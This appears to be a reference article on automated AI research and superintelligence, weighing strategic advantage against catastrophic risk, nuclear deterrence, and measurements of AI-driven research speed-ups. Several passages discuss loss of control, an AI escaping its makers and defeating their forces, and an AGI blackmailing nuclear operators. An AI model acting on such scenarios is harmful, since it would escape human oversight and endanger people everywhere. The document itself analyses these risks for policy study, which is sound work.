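# Automated AI research and superintelligence as both catastrophic risks and sources of strategic dominance

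## The two capabilities and the dilemma they create

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test new AI systems with little or no human labour. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI companies have begun to automate their research, but no one has built a superintelligence. Writers on strategy treat the two together because automated research may be the fastest way to reach superintelligence. Either could give a state a large military and economic lead over its rivals, so a government that holds back may fall behind. But developing either could also cause a catastrophe that harms the state that built it as much as anyone else.

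Most accounts place artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across a wide range of tasks, between today's AI and superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI. They expect AGI to come first, and their treaty would stop development before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, since such a system could set off rapid gains that nobody controls.

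### From automated research to superintelligence

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, on the condition, quoted by Gizmodo, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

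Good was still hopeful. The paper's abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In another passage, quoted on organism.earth, Good thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but his guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

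*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a current version of the argument and uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AI builds the next. The older name is recursive self-improvement, and Salvaggio (2026), in a sceptical essay titled *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase is. In the newer definition, a population of AI systems does the research and produces a successor, so there is no single self.

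Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person, and an owner who runs 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would nominally do the work of a million researchers. Only thousands of people do such work at the frontier today, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider only a tenfold speed-up in overall progress, which would still fit a decade of AI development into one year.

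Much of the disagreement is about the gap between those two numbers. Each additional researcher, human or AI, may contribute less than the last, and some tasks may be hard to automate. GovAI identifies both obstacles and thinks, on preliminary evidence, that the feedback loop could overcome them. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the experts the center gathered in July 2025 disagreed about how far automation could go.

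A recursion is a way of doing research, and an intelligence explosion is one possible result, which follows only if the rounds are fast enough and the gains do not soon level off. Neither term fits AI-assisted research, in which people still direct the work, but this is changing. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision.

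### Decisive strategic advantage

States worry about a rival's lead in AI chiefly because of what the rival could do with it. The extreme case is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition: "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it.

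Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A nuclear power can devastate an enemy and still be unable to rule it or prevent it from striking back.

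In Bostrom's account, either a government or an AI could hold a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reconstructs his argument that a system gains this advantage when it has enough intelligence relative to others, and that an intelligence explosion is a likely way for it to get that far ahead. The critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence so that it can be quantified, which leaves no way to measure how much is enough.

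Strategy writers have since applied the term mainly to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses it for the position of an actor whose advanced AI yields novel weapons and other technologies that transform attack and defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that any lead would put an actor in that position, including that progress may be too continuous for any single step to be decisive and that rivals may steal the leader's model.

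### Two questions about a dangerous capability

Most of the dangers from AI do not create this dilemma for states. The rough ratings below assess whether each capability could give a state a large advantage over its rivals, and whether it could cause a catastrophe that also harms that state. They assume that the arguments above are right.

| Capability | Advantage to a state | Catastrophe that also harms the owner |
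|---|---|---|
| Help for terrorists in making pathogens | Low | High |
| Better military drones | High | Low |
| Automated AI research | High | High |
| Superintelligence | High | High |

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite its limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI guidance could do far worse, especially with a pathogen, which copies itself and can turn a small release into a worldwide outbreak. They conclude that all nations have an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists. No government is safe from such an attack, and none gains much by giving strangers the ability to carry one out. Drones, by contrast, help the army that has them and may well start an arms race, but a failed drone programme does not threaten the country that ran it.

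Automated research is rated high for strategic advantage even without an intelligence explosion, because a steady gain in research speed could still put one state well ahead of the others. It is rated high for catastrophe because of the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A recursion would start with the safeguards used for current AI, which have limited reliability. Its operators could not learn by trial and error, because a large-scale test of the later stages would itself risk catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is highly likely in a recursion at full speed. Other researchers think it is much less likely, but a catastrophe only has to be possible and very large to justify the high rating.

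Reducing one kind of danger can leave the other unchanged. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate several futures by how much risk each carries. They rate a single American government project to build advanced AI as low risk for misuse, because few people would have access to the system, but high risk for loss of control, war between great powers and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because restricting access can keep the technology from terrorists without reassuring a rival state.

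### Why a rival fears success and failure alike

A state that develops superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it loses control, the system threatens people everywhere, including those in rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival state's survival is at stake in both cases. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, a country can usually take comfort when an enemy's weapons programme goes wrong.

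*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the builder is in a similar position. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power. That includes the builder's own forces, so a system that escaped its makers' control could defeat them too. The more decisive the promised advantage, the worse the consequences of losing control. Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage probably requires very fast progress, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Fast progress, however, leaves less time to develop methods of control.

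This does not settle what a state will do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards a dominant China and an uncontrolled AI as equally bad. A government that cares above all about national survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%, knowing that it is risking humanity's survival. Katzke and Futerman believe that states can escape this reasoning if each can be confident that the other is holding back. In the example, the same government would stop if it saw only a 5% chance of China building superintelligence.

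### Why the useful part is hard to give up separately

States could avoid the problem if they could keep the benefits of AI and give up only the dangerous part. Something like this is feasible for pathogens. A company can train its model to refuse, if imperfectly, requests for help with biological weapons, and most customers will lose nothing.

General ability does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous uses. A system that can design a drug has much of the knowledge needed to design a toxin. One that can write software, run experiments and interpret the results can do so for a bank, a weapons laboratory or the team building its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "superweapon" for a new weapon, invented with AI, that gives its owner a sudden and overwhelming military advantage. They think superintelligence would be more than a superweapon because it would speed up all future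 military innovation. Its breadth would also make it valuable to medicine and industry, so a state that gave it up would lose the civilian uses along with the military ones.

Katzke and Futerman partly disagree, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into a country's economy, so a ban could spare ordinary uses. That seems reasonable for a vast state project, whose energy use, chip purchases and movements of researchers would be hard to hide. It is less convincing for automated research inside a company that also sells AI to the public, where the same models and the same kinds of chips may serve both purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to distinguish threatening projects from datacentres that only run consumer services. Such inspections would be unnecessary if the difference were obvious from outside.

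### What a compute cap is and what it costs

Because the abilities are hard to separate, most proposed limits apply to an input needed to develop them. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI system, usually measured in FLOPs (elementary arithmetic operations). Chips are a practical input to limit because they are physical, specialised and expensive, and only a few firms can make the best ones.

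*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is at the strict end. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would rule out new training runs at a scale that companies had already passed by 2025. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

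A cap on computing power does not stop progress by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms yield more capable systems from the same computing power. Automated research makes this problem more serious because it would also find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence, which is harder to verify than counting chips.

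A state that accepted such terms would give up a lot. Scher and colleagues, who want the treaty, concede that it means forgoing beneficial uses of AI, surrendering the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. A country that is behind would give up its chance to overtake. Finke adds the loss of sovereignty. Governments may change their views on AI faster than on most other subjects, and if they do, they will want a way out of the agreement.

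Limits are still under discussion, however, and not only among campaigners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) describes Anthropic urging its competitors to pursue arms control for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would comply with a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They would rely instead on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence.

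## Whether a lead in AI could give one state lasting dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The argument behind that claim requires a lead in AI research to grow until rivals cannot catch up, and then to produce new weapons or a much larger economy. Those weapons or that wealth must then overcome the rivals' defences, including their nuclear forces.

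The argument for lasting dominance depends on all three steps. A research lead could well grow if companies manage to fully automate their research. Better research would probably produce better armed forces, though more slowly than the argument requires. Overcoming nuclear deterrence is the weakest step, because a state with well-protected nuclear weapons can devastate even an opponent with far better technology.

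### Wonder weapons and broader shifts in power

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee what AGI could mean for national security. The testimony draws on a paper that Mitre wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND. They identify five problems:

- AGI might suddenly produce a wonder weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever has it first.
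- It might alter the global balance of power through a broad shift in what makes states strong.
- It might help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction.
- It might become an independent actor that people cannot control.
- The race to build it might itself make war more likely.

The case for dominance depends on the wonder weapon and the broad shift. Hendrycks and colleagues call a wonder weapon a superweapon. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding holes in computer defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not retaliate in cyberspace, though it might still have its missiles. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, in which a splendid first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

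AI could bring about the broad shift without any single invention, by changing whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, or whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones. Mitre adds that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. This counts against the idea that the first state to reach AGI wins, since a country that reached it second could gain the advantage by adopting it faster.

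The political scientist James Fearon responds to the list in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). He thinks wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He worries more about AI helping terrorists.

### Whether a research lead would grow

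Two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either the United States or China could pull decisively ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a small gap could become very large once a country started an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei's statement is good evidence of what AI companies are planning for, but weaker evidence that the plan would work, because no one has yet completed a recursion.

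The leader would also have to keep its results secret. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax and think well-resourced states can access the labs' information. They use this to argue that sabotage is feasible, but lax security also makes it easier for a rival to steal the leader's model. The rival would still need chips to run the model, so a leader with far more computing power could stay ahead after a theft, though by a smaller margin.

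### From better research to better forces

AI has made great advances on well-defined problems such as chess and predicting the shapes of proteins. In some fields a solution can quickly become a product, such as a new drug, but weapons take longer. Fearon imagines an AGI working out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build factories and settle thousands of production details, and then an army would have to reorganise around the new weapon. The people involved want different things and keep information to themselves. Fearon compares the resulting limits to the laws of physics, citing Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual preferences can meet a short list of modest conditions.

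The comparison with Arrow's theorem goes too far. The theorem rules out a perfect way of making collective decisions, but an imperfect one can still be fast, as governments at war have often shown. A state could also let AI systems run more of the factory, which would leave fewer people to coordinate. There is still a delay, though, during which a rival can copy the idea or prepare a defence.

Enemies adapt to new weapons during a war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so fast that an army built around AI would need constant replacements, and its rate of resupply would limit what it could do. Good commanders avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes guess wrong. Germany's defeat of France in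 1940 relied on deception, and the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had seen through it sooner. An AGI might have chosen the same plan as the best one available, but the plan could still have failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to objections of this kind that the advantage lies less in any one superweapon than in developing and fielding breakthroughs faster than anyone else. This is a better argument than one that relies on a single superweapon, because a defence against one surprise may be useless against the next. But the delays occur in fielding, and a state that could invent a new missile every week but build one only every five years would not gain much from the extra inventions. Fearon comes close to agreeing with Hendrycks and Khoja, because he thinks the largest military gains may go to whoever uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient.

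Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. The evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. Most of this spending pays for office work that AI might do.

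These figures alone do not support a tenfold saving. Even if research and administration cost nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because the remaining 31% to 51% goes on production, including materials, components and physical labour. To reach ten, production would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale expects this because component prices include the cost of office work too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large price falls are plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but fuel, metal and welding would not fall in price the same way.

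### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can achieve

Before 1945, a state had to defeat its enemy's army to threaten its enemy's population. With nuclear weapons, a country that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, regards this change as the real nuclear revolution, more than the size of the explosions.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either. In an earlier age, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely, and its government has kept them despite American superiority. Little of this would change if AI made the American economy many times larger still.

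Fearon explains the change by comparing conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. The bids are risks of nuclear war, or even limited nuclear strikes. The weaker side can keep bidding, so the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more about what is at stake. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to extend its influence.

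A state with superintelligence could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival without either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence against its missiles. Nuclear weapons do not protect the states that have them from all pressure, however, or rule out war between them.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A secure second strike is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. States protect this ability by spreading their weapons among different systems. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and bombs on aircraft. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

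Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed each of these systems in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think AI would help an attacker with each, but that the defender has a countermeasure in most cases. The table combines their account with Fearon's.

| Target | How AI could help the attacker | How the defender could respond |
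|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, patrol protected waters |
| Mobile launchers | Search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than people can | Cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive faster |
| Command systems | Find software flaws that delay or block orders | Disconnect networks from the internet, duplicate them, arrange for retaliation without new orders |
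| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys | Fire more missiles and decoys, change course in flight, deliver bombs by other means |

Submarines are the hardest target because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar. Even other submarines have trouble detecting them, and some have collided underwater. Each may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose dozens of cities.

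Command systems may be easier to attack but harder to disable permanently. Fearon expects most cyberattacks on them to have only temporary effects, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons themselves before the system recovered. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the country no longer exists. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to bring about a nuclear response if an attack destroyed its leadership.

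All the parts of a disarming strike would have to succeed at nearly the same time. Fearon stresses how many things could go wrong with the sensors, the missiles, and the people carrying out thousands of separate tasks. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to work, and any single failure would ruin it, its chance of success would be about 37%. A real plan could survive some failures, but the attacker could not know the true odds, because no one can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. An AGI could run better simulations, but the attacker could not check them against reality before launching the strike.

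Missile defence is no more promising. An interceptor has to hit a warhead moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. A large attack could include hundreds of warheads and many more decoys, with less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would certainly not stop Russia's.

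Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a state worried about such a shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, or hide them on the seabed near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. These measures would restore deterrence, but a bomb hidden in a foreign city would be at risk of theft, accident and discovery.

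Fearon admits he has no answer to one possibility, that an AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal, although he considers mind control fanciful. Blackmail is more plausible and does not require a superintelligence. But an attacker would have to compromise nearly everyone who could order or carry out a launch, and a single person who reported the attempt could expose the plan.

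### What physics and computation rule out

Some limits would apply to any machine, however intelligent. Fearon cites a 2025 working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND, who look for such limits in physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. A superintelligence could not send anything faster than light. It also could not predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in a closed room, because it would lack the necessary information, so a defender can benefit from moving its launchers at random.

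Geist made a bolder argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), an admiring review of the book, explains the argument's two parts, one of which is about unreliable data. Sensors break and enemies plant false information, so an attacker needs some theory of which reports to ignore. It cannot get that theory from the reports without already knowing which to trust.

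The other part is about sensor fusion, which means combining many kinds of data into one picture. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible arrangements of the enemy's forces. More readings rule out some of them, but the computer must check each new reading against the others, and the work can grow faster than computing power. An attacker needs the answer before the launchers move again. According to Fearon, Geist holds that no computer could do this well enough for a splendid first strike.

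Lin cautions that results of this kind describe the worst case, that a real battlefield may be much easier, and that computers can find approximate answers to many problems they cannot solve exactly. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. If P does not equal NP, which is conjectured but unproven, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. Even then, most of the instances that matter may be solvable.

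The critics are right that it would be unwise to rest nuclear security on a theorem about worst cases, but their replies help an attacker less here than they would elsewhere. An attack plan based on an approximate answer that finds 95% of the enemy's submarines would be disastrous, because the remaining submarines could retaliate. The defender is also working to make the problem harder, and it can test its countermeasures against its own forces, which it knows far better than the attacker does. Geist's point about unreliable data is stronger than the complexity argument because it does not depend on how fast the computer is. Winter-Levy similarly considers the computational problems very hard but not necessarily impossible.

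### When a defender might be too slow

Most of these reassurances assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If adaptation is slower, even for a few years, those states are vulnerable in the meantime. Something similar happened in the Cold War. From roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it was never good enough to support a disarming strike.

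A fast intelligence explosion would make such windows more likely. Some changes would be easy to see, such as thousands of new satellites or large numbers of sensors at sea, but a rival could fail to notice better analysis of data that a state already collects. It might then not learn that its launchers had become easy to find, and so would have no reason to hide them better.

Pimpale sets out the most detailed plan for using an AI lead against a nuclear power. Satellites carrying radar and lasers would search the oceans for submarines, the lasers to a depth of about 200 metres, and underwater drones would follow any they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so make leaders less reluctant to attack.

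Pimpale argues that cost has prevented all this until now. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, which gives the defender the advantage. But that is a hundredfold fall, and the article forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile.

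Pimpale also assumes that the threatened state would respond by building expensive silos, submarines and launchers, but it could use cheaper decoys and netting. Interceptors in orbit also would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship. The plan is a serious warning about what a very large and lasting gap in AI might allow, especially against a country with few weapons and little room to hide them, but it is much less convincing against Russia or the United States.

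Many academic strategists also disagree with the US government about how complete a first strike must be. They think anything short of total success is worthless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would cause unbearable damage. The US government has long held a different view, known as damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI that could find only 90% of an enemy's weapons would still be valuable. It might make American threats more credible and so give the United States more influence in a crisis. Technology cannot settle this dispute, because it depends on how much loss a leader would accept.

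### How a false belief could start a war

Karl Mueller of RAND argues, in another chapter of the collection edited there, that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how soon it arrives or what it can do. A government that expected AI to make a rival unbeatable might attack first, even if the technology would not have done so. Leaders sometimes start wars they have a poor chance of winning because they think peace would be worse, as Japan's did in 1941.

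The same belief could push a state to race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants played US officials. Those who thought AGI would reward the first mover favoured a more aggressive response. The exercises cannot show what a real government would do, but they suggest that policy can depend on an estimate that no one can check.

States could misjudge AI's capabilities for years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a common pattern in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later trust it too little. It also argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. If so, exaggerated claims about an AI that can find every submarine do harm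 by weakening that confidence, even before such an AI exists.

That harm would probably come from hasty precautions. Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike because of better AI. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A government that doubted it could retaliate after an attack might also let junior officers launch weapons, move its mobile launchers faster or fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. These measures would make retaliation more certain, but they would also increase the risk of an accident.

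False beliefs will not necessarily lead to war. Weisiger thinks preventive attacks are unlikely if leaders understand how small the first-mover advantage is. Mueller points out that China might be happy to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and use it better. The experts disagree about whether more time would help. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, sees the most danger in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's case also depends on openness, the condition racing states are least likely to accept.

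### What a leader would still gain

A large lead in AI would be very valuable even if nuclear deterrence survives, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest would have to rely on allies or conventional forces, and a country that had adopted AI well could have an overwhelming advantage over them. Weisiger expects the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, already clear in the Iraq War, to widen.

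Between nuclear powers, the state leading in AI might make gains in places that one side does not consider vital. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks early users of AGI could make similar gains. In an attack on Taiwan, for example, better targeting might allow China to disable American forces in the region before they could respond. He expects the advantage to shrink once both sides have the technology. AGI would then probably favour the defence, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

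Cyber operations are the area of greatest uncertainty. They have mostly achieved less strategically than expected, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) attributes mainly to a shortage of expert operators. AI can relieve that shortage, so past results are a poor guide to future ones. A state that could repair all its own systems while disabling an enemy's communications would have a real military advantage, at least for a time. But both sides can use AI to find and repair flaws, and an attack over the internet cannot directly reach a computer that isn't connected to it.

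Even a state that won a war might fail to rule the loser. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI-written propaganda would solve this problem, because people who suspected a message came from an enemy's AI might resist harder. A state willing to govern by mass surveillance and robot soldiers might do better, but it would first have to occupy the country, and a nuclear-armed opponent could still make that too dangerous to try.

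## Measurements of automated AI research and of national leads

For one state to dominate the others through AI, its research lead would first have to grow. Whether it does depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how far apart the leading countries already are. AI companies rarely publish relevant figures, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released some, and outside evaluators spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic.

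### Getting more from the same computing power

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Most AI tests stop being useful within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right, so the researchers used statistics to place many tests and models on a single scale, which let them compare models from different years. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach the same level fell about sixfold each year.

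Gains of this size help explain why Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. According to an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan believes a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run.

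The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Before the final training run, developers also need computing power for experiments and for generating data. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cheap final run may depend on thousands of expensive experiments, but a rival that stole the resulting recipe could repeat the run without repeating the experiments.

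### How much faster one company is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

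The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

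*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

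Gaining twice as many index points a year means twice the progress only if a point is worth as much at the top of the scale as lower down. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI could be much worse at choosing which research question to pursue, which has no clear answer.

Other measures have different weaknesses:

- **Length of tasks.** Researchers often track how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, object that nobody knows what length would correspond to automating a programmer's job, or whether any length would.
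- **Staff surveys.** In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the wording was a problem, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.
- **Pretraining loss.** This measures how well a model predicts text before the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems. It misses everything gained in that later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3.

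Kaplan discusses loss because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to set limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief executive also wants to slow AI development. Progress can appear faster or slower depending on the measure used. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the ability index showed no similar acceleration.

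### Why the researchers must have sped up even more

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If the runs do not grow faster, the algorithms must account for the whole acceleration, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which means that progress rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. A two- to threefold gain therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy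 ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, but this is weak confirmation because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. The estimate also depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. A threefold gain would need only about five times as much labour if labour had twice the weight of computing power, but 27 times as much if it had half the weight.

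Faster coding alone would not produce such gains. A discussion of an estimate by Kwa, another METR researcher, uses the example of a person who spends half the working day on code and half on other tasks that have to keep pace with it. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, this person could get at most twice as much done. A tenfold gain would require AI to help with most of the other work too, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

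### When automated research would accelerate by itself

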